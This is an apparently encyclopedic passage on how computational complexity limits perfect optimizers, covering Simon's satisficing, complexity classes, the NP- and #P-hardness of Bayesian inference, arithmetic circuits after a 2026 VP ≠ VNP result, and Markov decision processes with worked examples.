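# Computational intractability of optimal planning and inference as a limit on agents

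## What a perfect optimizer would have to compute

A perfect optimizer is an agent whose every action maximizes expected utility, given its evidence and its model of the world. Economists have long used such agents to model firms and consumers, and decision theorists treat them as the standard of rational choice. One objection is that no physical agent can be a perfect optimizer, because the calculations are too long for any brain or computer to finish. This objection is about computation rather than knowledge, since an agent with poor evidence and a crude model is still a perfect optimizer if it works out everything they imply and acts accordingly. Whether an agent can do that is partly a mathematical question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

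### The calculation

Write *e* for the agent's evidence, *a* for an action, *s* for a possible outcome and *U*(*s*) for the value of that outcome to the agent. The expected utility of the action is

EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) · *U*(*s*)

For each action, a perfect optimizer multiplies the value of every outcome by the outcome's probability, given the action and the evidence, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest sum.

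To use the formula, an agent must find the probabilities, find the best plan, and predict the replies of other agents. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, works out a small case, the sale of a house. Offers arrive day by day, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller needs to know the probability of every possible offer on every coming day. The seller also needs a plan, because the lowest price worth accepting today depends on what will happen after a refusal. Simon showed that this price equals the expected receipts from refusing and then following the best plan, so the seller can calculate it for each day by working backward from the last.

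Suppose a seller must sell a house by Friday and gets one offer each day of $200,000, $250,000 or $300,000, all equally likely. Waiting for Friday is worth $250,000 on average, so the seller should refuse $200,000 on Thursday. Waiting for Thursday is therefore worth about $266,700, so on Wednesday the seller should accept only $300,000. If the buyers reason too, the seller must also account for their replies. A buyer who has heard about the Friday deadline will bid low, so the seller has to predict what buyers will offer based on their own predictions of the seller.

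A problem with three prices and three days can be solved by hand, but the difficulty grows with the number of things that matter. A model that describes the world by *n* yes-or-no facts (the roof is sound, interest rates will rise) has 2ⁿ possible states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and three hundred give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

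### Simon's objection

Simon criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who has full information, stable preferences and enough computational skill to find the best option every time. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. His main example was chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. On two middle-game positions, Simon tried looking for a good move instead of the best one. He looked for lines that lead to a clearly won position and checked the opponent's replies to those, which cut the number of variations to fewer than 100.

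In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) used the term satisficing for a way of choosing in which the agent sets a level of aspiration, searches, and takes the first option that reaches it. Economists replied, in an argument Simon credits to George Stigler, that the agent could count the effort of searching as a cost and maximize utility with that cost included. But this makes the optimization problem bigger, because the agent must also estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that was already too complex to calculate.

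*From substantive to procedural rationality* holds that, for most problems people meet, no procedure within their powers finds the optimum. Simon treated this as an empirical fact about a complicated world and modest brains, not as a theorem, and added that there was "no logical reason why this needs to be so". Computers moved the boundary only a little. Even in chess, a far smaller problem than those of everyday life, the optimum remained out of reach for both people and computers.

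The argument has a weak point, because a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty applicants can be paired with twenty jobs in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet a standard algorithm needs only thousands of steps to find a pairing that gives everyone a job they can do, or to show that none exists. Simon's 10²⁴ variations rule out only the method of trying them all. To show that the problem itself is hard, one has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

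### Problems, instances and running time

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem, which is a general question, from an instance, which is one concrete case of it. "Can every applicant get a suitable job?" is a problem, and one firm's list of applicants and vacancies is an instance. They measure running time against the written length of the input. This matters most for numbers, because a short numeral can denote an enormous quantity. Sixty binary digits are enough for a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Searching for a factor of such a number by trying every smaller one takes a number of steps that grows with the number itself, while Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes a number that grows only with how many digits they have.

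An algorithm's running time on inputs of length *n* is the longest time it takes on any input of that length, known as the worst case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Doubling the input length makes an *n*³ algorithm take eight times as long, while adding just one unit to the length doubles the running time of a 2ⁿ algorithm.

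Polynomial time is the usual but rough formal stand-in for "feasible". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates hard problems in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Trying every group of 300 among *n* users takes on the order of *n*³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical. The problem becomes hard in the formal sense only when the group size is part of the input and can grow.

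Researchers compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem *X* to problem *Y* is an efficient translation of each instance of *X* into an instance of *Y* with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for *Y* also gives a fast algorithm for *X*. For example, finding *k* mutual strangers in a network of friends reduces to finding *k* mutual friends. The reduction builds a new network that links two people exactly when they are not friends in the old one, so a group of mutual strangers in the old network becomes a group of mutual friends in the new one. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, which makes complete problems the hardest in their class.

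Reductions also connect these abstract problems to agents, because any yes-or-no question can be turned into a decision by offering an agent a prize for the right answer. The question alone determines the answer, so the probability of "yes" given the evidence is 1 or 0, and a perfect optimizer wins the prize every time. An agent that made all such decisions perfectly would therefore solve every instance of every problem it could be given.

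### The classes in order

The classes that matter for agents form a ladder. NP-complete problems, for instance, are the hardest on the second rung.

| Class | What it contains | Example | Polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Problems with a polynomial-time algorithm | Give every applicant a suitable job | Yes, by definition |
| NP | Problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time | Plan a delivery round within a mileage limit | None known |
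| #P | Counting the solutions of an NP problem | Count the ways to give every applicant a suitable job | None known |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time | Push all the crates in a cramped warehouse onto marked squares, as in the puzzle Sokoban | None known |
| EXPTIME | Problems solvable in exponential time | Decide whether White can force a win in chess on an *n* × *n* board | Proved impossible |
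| NEXP | Problems whose solutions one can check in exponential time | Tile a square floor with matching edges, given the tile patterns, the corner tile and the side length as a numeral | Proved impossible |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves in all cases | Tell whether a computer program will ever stop | Proved impossible, at any speed |

Counting solutions, the kind of problem in #P, can be much harder than finding one, the kind in NP. Suppose a grid has a 1 wherever applicant *i* can do job *j* and a 0 elsewhere. For each way of pairing applicants with jobs, the product of the corresponding entries is 1 if everyone's job is suitable and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products over all pairings, called the permanent of the grid, is therefore the number of pairings that work. Finding one such pairing takes polynomial time, but counting them all is #P-complete, as Leslie Valiant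 showed in the 1970s. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the terms, yet computing it takes only polynomial time.

Sokoban illustrates why PSPACE seems to contain problems outside NP. The shortest solution to a puzzle can require exponentially many pushes, so even checking it would take too long, but storing the crates' positions at any moment takes very little memory.

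### Proved and conjectured

Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXP contains the one before it. #P consists of counting problems rather than yes-or-no questions, so it fits only loosely between NP and PSPACE. Theorems show that some of these classes are strictly larger than others, but the remaining separations are only conjectured.

P and EXPTIME differ. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. It asks whether a program *M*, given its own text as input, answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the length of the text. A computer can settle this in exponential time by running *M* for up to 2ⁿ steps. Suppose that a program *K* could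 settle it in polynomial time, and that *K*'s text is padded with idle lines until *K* is sure to finish within the limit when given that text. If *K* then answers "yes", it is wrong because it has not answered "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because it has answered "no" within the limit. So *K* cannot exist. EXPTIME-complete and NEXP-complete problems therefore have no polynomial-time algorithms, since any such algorithm would yield a *K* by reduction.

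One form of the claim about agents is therefore a theorem, provided that physical agents compute nothing that an ordinary computer could not. No such agent makes the best choice in every conceivable decision, because some decisions are bets on whether a program will stop. Nor does any agent limited to polynomial time choose correctly in all bets on *n* × *n* chess. Neither result depends on an unproven mathematical conjecture, but both concern rather strange decisions. Much of ordinary inference and planning falls in lower complexity classes, for which no such proof is known. Because P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the three steps between them (P to NP, NP to PSPACE, PSPACE to EXPTIME) must be between classes that differ, but nobody has proved which. In December 2026 it was still unknown whether P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE is the safer conjecture, because it follows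 from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP.

Most experts believe that P and NP differ. Fortnow believes so because if they were equal, there would be a fast way to find a needle in any haystack, even one with almost no structure to guide the search. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to the Facebook problem, so a fast algorithm for any of them would solve them all. The failure to find one is evidence, though not proof, that P and NP differ.

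The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP changed only slightly in autumn 2026. He lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow algorithms for NP-complete problems must be. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result implies the permanent cannot be computed in a polynomial number of steps using only additions and multiplications. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so the result did not settle whether P ≠ NP. The next day, Aaronson raised his estimate to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

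Experts disagree far more about when a proof of P ≠ NP will come than about whether the conjecture is true. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported a feeling "in my bones" that a proof was not far off, after a week in which AI had proved several lower bounds that had seemed almost as difficult. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on December 3, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He argued that a proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody understands computation well enough to do that. For the question about agents, whether the conjecture is true matters more than when it is proved, and both think it is true.

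### From "hard" to "no agent can"

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave much undecided about what agents can do. Fortnow notes that software could still work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true but the algorithm too slow to use. There are four reasons a hardness theorem doesn't show that no agent can do the job.

Basic hardness theorems are about finding exact answers. Suppose a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, and wants as few guards as possible. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple procedure never uses more than twice the minimum. The museum picks a corridor with no guard at either end, posts a guard at both ends, and repeats until every corridor has a guard. No two of the picked corridors share an end, so any valid arrangement needs a different guard for each of them, and the procedure uses only two for each. A museum that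 does this is not a perfect optimizer, but whether any extra guards matter depends on what they cost.

The theorems are also about the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and these may be rare or contrived. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, since good software now solves or closely approximates many practical instances. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) advises a student who wanted to encounter a hard problem to look for one, because ordinary work seldom involves one.

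A complexity class describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but it doesn't bound the time a single instance takes. Ordinary chess, on its board of 64 squares, is one finite game. In principle, a table listing the right move for every position would play it perfectly with a single lookup, and no theorem about *n* × *n* boards excludes that. In practice, the table would be too large. Simon based his objection on size, comparing the number of possibilities with the speed of actual machines. *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) still argued this way: neither deep search of a few lines nor shallow search of many comes close to exhausting the tree of moves. Such an argument can apply to a real agent where a theorem does not, but a better algorithm or a faster computer can overturn it. Exponential growth also doesn't guarantee a long running time, since an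 algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001*n*) steps needs only two steps for an input of a million symbols.

The last gap is that a theorem about planning problems in general need not apply to the problems one agent faces, which may share some feature that makes them easy. Simon helped find such a case around 1960. A company facing uncertain demand has to decide how much to produce, how many people to employ and how much stock to hold, and in general that calculation is very difficult. But if every cost is a quadratic function, a simple linear formula gives the best decision, and the company needs only the average of future sales rather than the whole probability distribution. Given that model, the company can optimize perfectly with very little computing. Simon cautioned that decisions that are optimal in the simplified model are, at best, satisfactory in the real world.

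## Exact Bayesian inference

The expected-utility formula requires the probabilities P(*s* | *a*, *e*). With more than a few dozen yes-or-no facts, an agent cannot store a probability for each state. Bayesian networks solve this by describing the whole distribution compactly, but computing probabilities from a network is NP-hard in general.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables. Arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

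Suppose a buyer is inspecting an old house. The wiring is new with probability 0.3. The lights flicker with probability 0.1 if the wiring is new and 0.8 if it is old. These numbers come from a two-variable example in Darwiche (2013), *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The network has one arrow, from wiring to lights. New wiring and flickering lights occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and old wiring and flickering lights with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The lights therefore flicker with probability 0.59, and a buyer who sees them flicker should assign a probability of 0.03/0.59, or about 5%, to the wiring being new.

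The general query has the same form. For a variable *X* and evidence *e*,

P(*X* = *x* | *e*) = P(*x*, *e*) / P(*e*)

and each of the two probabilities on the right is a sum of products, with one product for every combination of values of the remaining variables. If 300 yes-or-no variables have at most three parents each, no table needs more than eight rows, so 2,400 numbers are enough to describe a distribution over 2³⁰⁰ states. The sum behind a query can still have nearly 2³⁰⁰ terms.

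An agent can also use inference of this kind to choose actions. Gregory Cooper, a researcher in medical computing, showed in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* how to solve decision problems with inference algorithms. For a single decision, one can add a yes-or-no variable that is true with probability equal to the utility of the outcome, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability that this variable is true, given an action and the evidence, is then the action's rescaled expected utility. A perfect optimizer with a few actions to choose from, and no later decisions to plan, only has to compute this probability once for each action.

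### Cooper's reduction

Cooper (1990) showed in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that no method can do exact inference in polynomial time on every belief network, unless P = NP. The proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to exact inference. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

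Lecture notes from the University of Illinois lay out how to turn such a formula into a network:

1. Each variable of the formula becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause becomes an OR node, whose parents are the variables in the clause. Its table contains only zeros and ones, and makes the node true exactly when the clause is true.
3. A chain of AND nodes collects the clauses. The first AND node is true if clauses 1 and 2 are both true, the next if the first AND node and clause 3 are both true, and so on to the last node, *Y*.

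The chain keeps the network small. A single AND node with all *m* clauses as parents would need a table with 2ᵐ rows, while each AND node in the chain needs four rows and each OR node at most eight. The network is therefore not much larger than the formula, and a computer can build it quickly.

Tossing the coins picks an assignment at random, and *Y* is true exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. Each assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so P(*Y* = true) is above zero if at least one assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. An algorithm that computed this probability in polynomial time would thus solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

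The network for the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃) has three coins, two OR nodes and one AND node, *Y*. The coins can land in eight ways.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₁ or *x*₂ | not *x*₁ or *x*₃ | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
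| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so P(*Y* = true) = 0.5. Multiplying the two clauses' probabilities of being true, 0.75 each, is quicker but gives the wrong answer, 0.5625, because both clauses depend on *x*₁. If no two clauses shared a variable, multiplying would work and the problem would be easy. The difficulty comes entirely from shared variables, and in a large formula each variable can link many clauses.

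### Counting solutions

In the example, every assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so P(*Y* = true) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ gives that number. Exact inference can therefore count satisfying assignments as well as determine whether any exist, which makes it #P-hard. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) credits this result to a 1996 paper by Dan Roth.

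When every clause has only two literals, as in the example, a fast algorithm can decide whether a satisfying assignment exists, but Valiant showed that counting the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete. Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast counting algorithm would make it possible to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly, as described in Computational Complexity. The hierarchy contains NP, and it also includes questions such as whether some first move is good against every reply, as well as questions with longer alternations of "some" and "every", provided the number of alternations is fixed. Exact inference could remain infeasible even if P = NP, because nobody knows how to turn a fast algorithm for NP into a fast counting algorithm.

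Inference is also no harder than counting. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) points out that inference is not strictly in #P, because counts are whole numbers and probabilities are fractions. Inference is instead #P-equivalent, meaning that it is #P-hard and that multiplying its answer by an easily computed number gives the answer to a counting problem in #P. *A Structured View on Weighted Counting with Relations to Counting, Quantum Computation* (2017) proves this equivalence for probabilistic graphical models in general, which include Bayesian networks.

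A computer can also do exact inference in very little memory by going through the states one at a time and keeping a running total. A proof that no polynomial-time program can do exact inference would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE, which is still a conjecture. The worst networks "probably" need exponential time, according to the University of Illinois notes. That belief usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was disproved in October 2026, so the reductions now support only the weaker claim that polynomial time is not enough if P ≠ NP.

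### Other questions about the same network

An agent may want an exact probability, the single most probable explanation of what it observes, or only to know whether a bet is worth taking. Each of these questions has its own complexity, which the table gives for the example, with the questions put in the yes-or-no form that complexity theorists classify.

| Question | In the example | Complexity |
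|---|---|---|
| Most probable full explanation | Is there a complete assignment that has probability above 0.1 and makes *Y* true? | NP-complete |
| Threshold | Is P(*Y* = true) above 0.4? | PP-complete |
| Best explanation of some variables | Is there a value of *x*₂ that occurs together with *Y* = true with probability above 0.25? | NP^PP-complete |

The most probable full explanation is the easiest of the three to find. Park and Darwiche note that computing the probability of a complete state is trivial, since it only requires multiplying table entries, so the only difficulty is choosing among the states. Shimony's 1994 paper *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proved that this choice is NP-hard even when the size of the network's description grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The proof still holds under various restrictions on the shape of the graph, and the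 same technique restricts the graphs that Cooper's reduction needs.

Suppose a ticket costs *p* dollars and pays $1 if *Y* is true. A perfect optimizer that cares only about money buys the ticket if P(*Y* = true) is above the threshold *p* and refuses it if the probability is below *p*. The class PP, which contains NP, consists of the problems that reduce to asking whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

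Comparing P(*Y* = true) with a given price is little easier for the agent than computing the probability itself. The probability is always a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so *n* + 1 comparisons are enough to determine it if each price is chosen to halve the remaining range. Anyone who saw the agent's decisions on tickets at those prices could therefore calculate the number of satisfying assignments.

The agent cannot settle all such comparisons by tossing the coins many times and keeping score, since majorities can be too narrow. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) notes that the margin can depend exponentially on the size of the input. With 100 variables, a single assignment shifts the probability by less than 10⁻³⁰. A mistake at that margin costs less than 10⁻³⁰ dollars on a $1 ticket, so only an agent that insists on perfection needs to avoid it. (Whether an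 agent can always avoid costly mistakes is a question about approximate inference.)

Diagnosis usually calls for the best explanation of some variables, which researchers call the maximum a posteriori hypothesis, or MAP. An engineer who investigates a fault wants the most probable combination of sound and broken parts, whatever the currents and pressures inside the machine may have been. There are two tempting shortcuts, and Park and Darwiche warn that neither is reliable:

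- **Find the most probable full explanation and ignore the variables of no interest.** In the example, the four satisfying assignments are equally probable once the agent learns that *Y* is true. An algorithm may therefore return the one in which *x*₂ is false, although *x*₂ is true in three of the four and so has a probability of 0.75.
- **Pick the most probable value of each variable separately.** If exactly one of three equally suspect parts has failed, each part is sound with probability 2/3. But the combination in which all three are sound is impossible.

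MAP combines the difficulties of searching and counting. The agent must search through exponentially many combinations of values for the variables it cares about, and to evaluate each one it must sum over all the other variables. This combination corresponds to the class NP^PP, which contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in a single step.

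To prove that MAP is complete for this class, Park and Darwiche used a network like Cooper's. They started from an NP^PP-complete problem about formulas, which asks whether some setting of the first *k* variables makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the rest. Let *q* be a setting of those *k* variables, and let *f* be the fraction of settings of the rest that then satisfy the formula. The coins give

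P(*q*, *Y* = true) = *f* / 2ᵏ

so *f* is more than one half exactly when this probability is above 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. In the example, with *x*₂ as the only chosen variable, setting it to true satisfies the formula in three of four cases. The probability is 3/8, which is above the threshold of 1/4.

MAP remains hard without certainties like those in the OR and AND nodes, which may be rare in real tables. Park and Darwiche proved that it stays NP^PP-complete even if every table entry is as close to 1/2 as one likes, the network has only two layers and there is no evidence. MAP is still NP-complete on polytrees, networks so sparse that ordinary probability queries become easy. But the difficulty depends heavily on the number of variables to explain. With ten yes-or-no variables, an agent can compare all 1,024 combinations, and the remaining difficulty is computing probabilities.

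### Networks as polynomials

All of these hardness results depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP. However, a theorem of November 2026 makes it possible to prove a limit without such a conjecture for a broad family of methods, those that use only additions and multiplications. The theorem applies to inference because a Bayesian network can be written as a polynomial.

Darwiche gives each value of each variable an indicator, which is 1 if the evidence allows that value and 0 if it does not. For the house, let *N* and *O* be the indicators for new and old wiring, and *F* and *S* those for flickering and steady lights. The network polynomial is

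0.03*NF* + 0.27*NS* + 0.56*OF* + 0.14*OS*

with one term for each state. A buyer who sees the lights flicker sets *F* = 1 and *S* = 0, and leaves *N* and *O* at 1 because the wiring is unknown. The polynomial then has the value 0.59, the probability of the evidence. Its derivative with respect to *N* is 0.03, the probability of new wiring together with the evidence, and dividing by 0.59 again gives about 5%. In the general form the table entries are also variables of the polynomial, so the buyer can change the 0.3 or the 0.8 without starting again.

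The written-out polynomial always has exponentially many terms, but factoring can shorten it. For 30 independent coins, it has more than a billion terms but factors into 30 sums, one for each coin. An arithmetic circuit represents such a factored form as a diagram of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. Its inputs are indicators and table entries, as *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2012) describes.

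Circuits suit an agent that has to answer many questions about the same network, because it can build the circuit once and then evaluate it for each new piece of evidence. Darwiche showed that computing all the circuit's first derivatives takes time proportional to its size, and these derivatives give the updated probability of every unobserved variable at once. The approach works well if the circuit is small, as it is for networks of low treewidth (those close to a tree). Exact inference would be feasible if every network had a polynomial-size circuit and agents could find it.

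### The consequence of VP ≠ VNP

Some networks have no such circuit. VP is the class of polynomials, with limits on degree and number of variables, that polynomial-size circuits can compute. VNP contains the sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Network polynomials have this form. Anthropic and OpenAI have proved that the two classes differ, so no polynomial-size circuit computes the permanent, which counts the ways to give every applicant a suitable job.

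The theorem is about the permanent, so applying it to inference takes a further derivation. Suppose that *n* applicants each independently pick one of *n* jobs at random. Applicant *i* picks job *j* with probability *aᵢⱼ*, and picks no job with the remaining probability. A Bayesian network for this has a variable for each applicant's pick and, for each pair of applicants, a test node that is true if they picked two different jobs. A chain of AND nodes combines the tests into a final node *Y*, which is true exactly when every applicant has a job that nobody else picked. The probability of each complete pairing is the product of its entries *aᵢⱼ*, so P(*Y* = true) is the sum of these products over all pairings, which is the permanent of the matrix of probabilities. For example, if one applicant picks the two jobs with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the other with 0.3 and 0.7, then P(*Y* = true)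 = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

This network has on the order of *n*² nodes, and all its tables are of polynomial size. If a polynomial-size circuit computed its polynomial for all values of the table entries, we could fix the tables of the test and AND nodes at their zeros and ones, set the indicators to select *Y* = true, and replace each leftover probability with 1 minus the rest of its row. This would give a polynomial-size circuit that computes the permanent of every grid of probabilities. It would also compute the permanent of every grid of numbers, because two polynomials that agree on all small positive values are identical. If VP ≠ VNP, no such circuit exists, so polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute every network's polynomial for all parameter values, whether or not P = NP.

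According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that the circuits need at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) gates for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's proof gives the same form of bound with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Three months earlier, OpenAI had proved a lower bound on the order of *n*² log log *n*, barely more than the *n*² entries a circuit must read. Both new bounds exceed every polynomial but are far below exponential. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates.

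The bound also grows slowly with the number of applicants, *n*. As an illustration, if *c* = 1 (it could be smaller) and logarithms are base 2, the bound is *n*² gates for 256 applicants and reaches *n*³ only at 134 million. Any computer could easily handle a circuit with 256² gates. The theorem therefore rules out polynomial growth, but it does not show that circuits for networks of ordinary size must be too large to use.

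The theorem is also limited to circuits that add and multiply, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that it is impossible to compute the permanent in polynomial time. An ordinary program works on particular numbers and can inspect their digits. For example, it can tell in polynomial time whether the number of suitable pairings is odd or even by computing the determinant instead of the permanent, since changing the signs of some terms never changes whether a sum of whole numbers is odd. Computational Complexity gives another reason to think algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Deciding whether a simple formula of ANDs and ORs can ever be true is NP-complete, whereas a fast randomized test decides whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero.

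*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that inference can be fast even when no small circuit exists. It studies marginalization, the summing out of variables that inference requires. Assuming that polynomial-time programs cannot solve every problem in #P, it shows that a program can marginalize some simple functions in polynomial time although no polynomial-size circuit of the usual kind represents them. A program that answers ordinary queries needs to handle only indicators of 0 and 1, but a circuit for the polynomial must be correct for every value.

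The gap closes for the more demanding task of marginalizing under virtual evidence, where indicators can take values other than 0 and 1, as when a witness is only partly reliable. Broadrick and colleagues proved that if an idealized machine that handles each real number as a single unit can marginalize a function efficiently under virtual evidence, the function has small circuits. If VP ≠ VNP, then no such machine can do so for every Bayesian network. The job network shows this, because making all picks equally probable and using the *aᵢⱼ* as indicators again produces the permanent, up to a constant factor. For digital computers, which work on digits, the hardness of exact inference remains a conjecture.

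## Planning when the agent can see the state

An agent that acts repeatedly must consider how each action affects what it can do later. If the agent always sees the current state and knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state, its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Finding an optimal plan for an MDP is easy when the states are few enough to list, but provably infeasible in the general case when a short description stands for exponentially many states.

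### The Bellman equation

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore its history. If there is no fixed last step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

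The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and always acts optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′) ]

The best action is the one that achieves the maximum. A rule that gives an action for each state is called a policy.

Suppose a landlord owns a house that is either good or shabby. A good house earns $10,000 a year in rent and has a 1/2 probability of becoming shabby by the next year. A shabby house earns $2,000 a year and stays shabby. The landlord can instead leave a shabby house empty for a year and renovate it, which earns no rent but makes it good. The landlord values a dollar earned next year at half a dollar earned this year, so γ = 0.5.

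Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, puts those values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. After *k* rounds, the result is the value of having *k* years left. In thousands of dollars:

| Years left | Good house | Shabby, rent it out | Shabby, renovate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | **2** | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | **5** |
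| 3 | 14.5 | 4.5 | **6.5** |
| 4 | 15.25 | 5.25 | **7.25** |
| No end | 16 | 6 | **8** |

With two years left, for example, a good house is worth 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 13. Renovating is worthwhile unless this is the last year. The error halves with every round in this example, and in general each round multiplies it by at most γ.

### Why a list of states makes planning easy

Working backward in this way over a finite horizon is called dynamic programming, and Simon's house seller used it. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each step of the horizon takes about ten million multiplications, so the method is fast only if the horizon is reasonably short. When the horizon is written as a numeral, a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps, and computing an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete even with every state listed.

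For an infinite horizon with discounting, the agent can use linear programming, which finds the minimum or maximum of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The landlord's linear program is to minimize *V*(good) + *V*(shabby) subject to:

- *V*(good) ≥ 10 + 0.25 *V*(good) + 0.25 *V*(shabby)
- *V*(shabby) ≥ 2 + 0.5 *V*(shabby)
- *V*(shabby) ≥ 0.5 *V*(good)

Each action available in a state gives one inequality, which requires the state's value to be at least what that action yields. The smallest values that satisfy all three inequalities are 16 and 8.

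*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, showed that solving Markov decision processes is complete for P, which places it among the hardest problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. Splitting the work among many processors therefore most likely cannot make planning dramatically faster, although it can if no action has a random outcome.

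### The discount factor and the 2026 algorithm

A polynomial-time algorithm can take more steps as the number of digits in its input grows. One example is Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers slow each of its arithmetic operations and may also increase the number of operations it needs. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids the second effect because the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons it performs depends only on the number of variables and inequalities.

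Value iteration on an MDP can become very slow as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.999999, it may need about 693,000 rounds to halve the error, and each additional 9 in γ multiplies that number by ten. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, is often much faster. It computes the exact value of a policy, switches to any action that looks better given those values, and repeats until nothing improves. For example, a landlord might start with a policy of never renovating. Under that policy, a good house is worth about 14.67 and a shabby one 4. Renovating a shabby house would be worth half of 14.67, or about 7.33, so the landlord switches to renovating. The new values are 16 and 8, and no further switch helps, so the algorithm stops.

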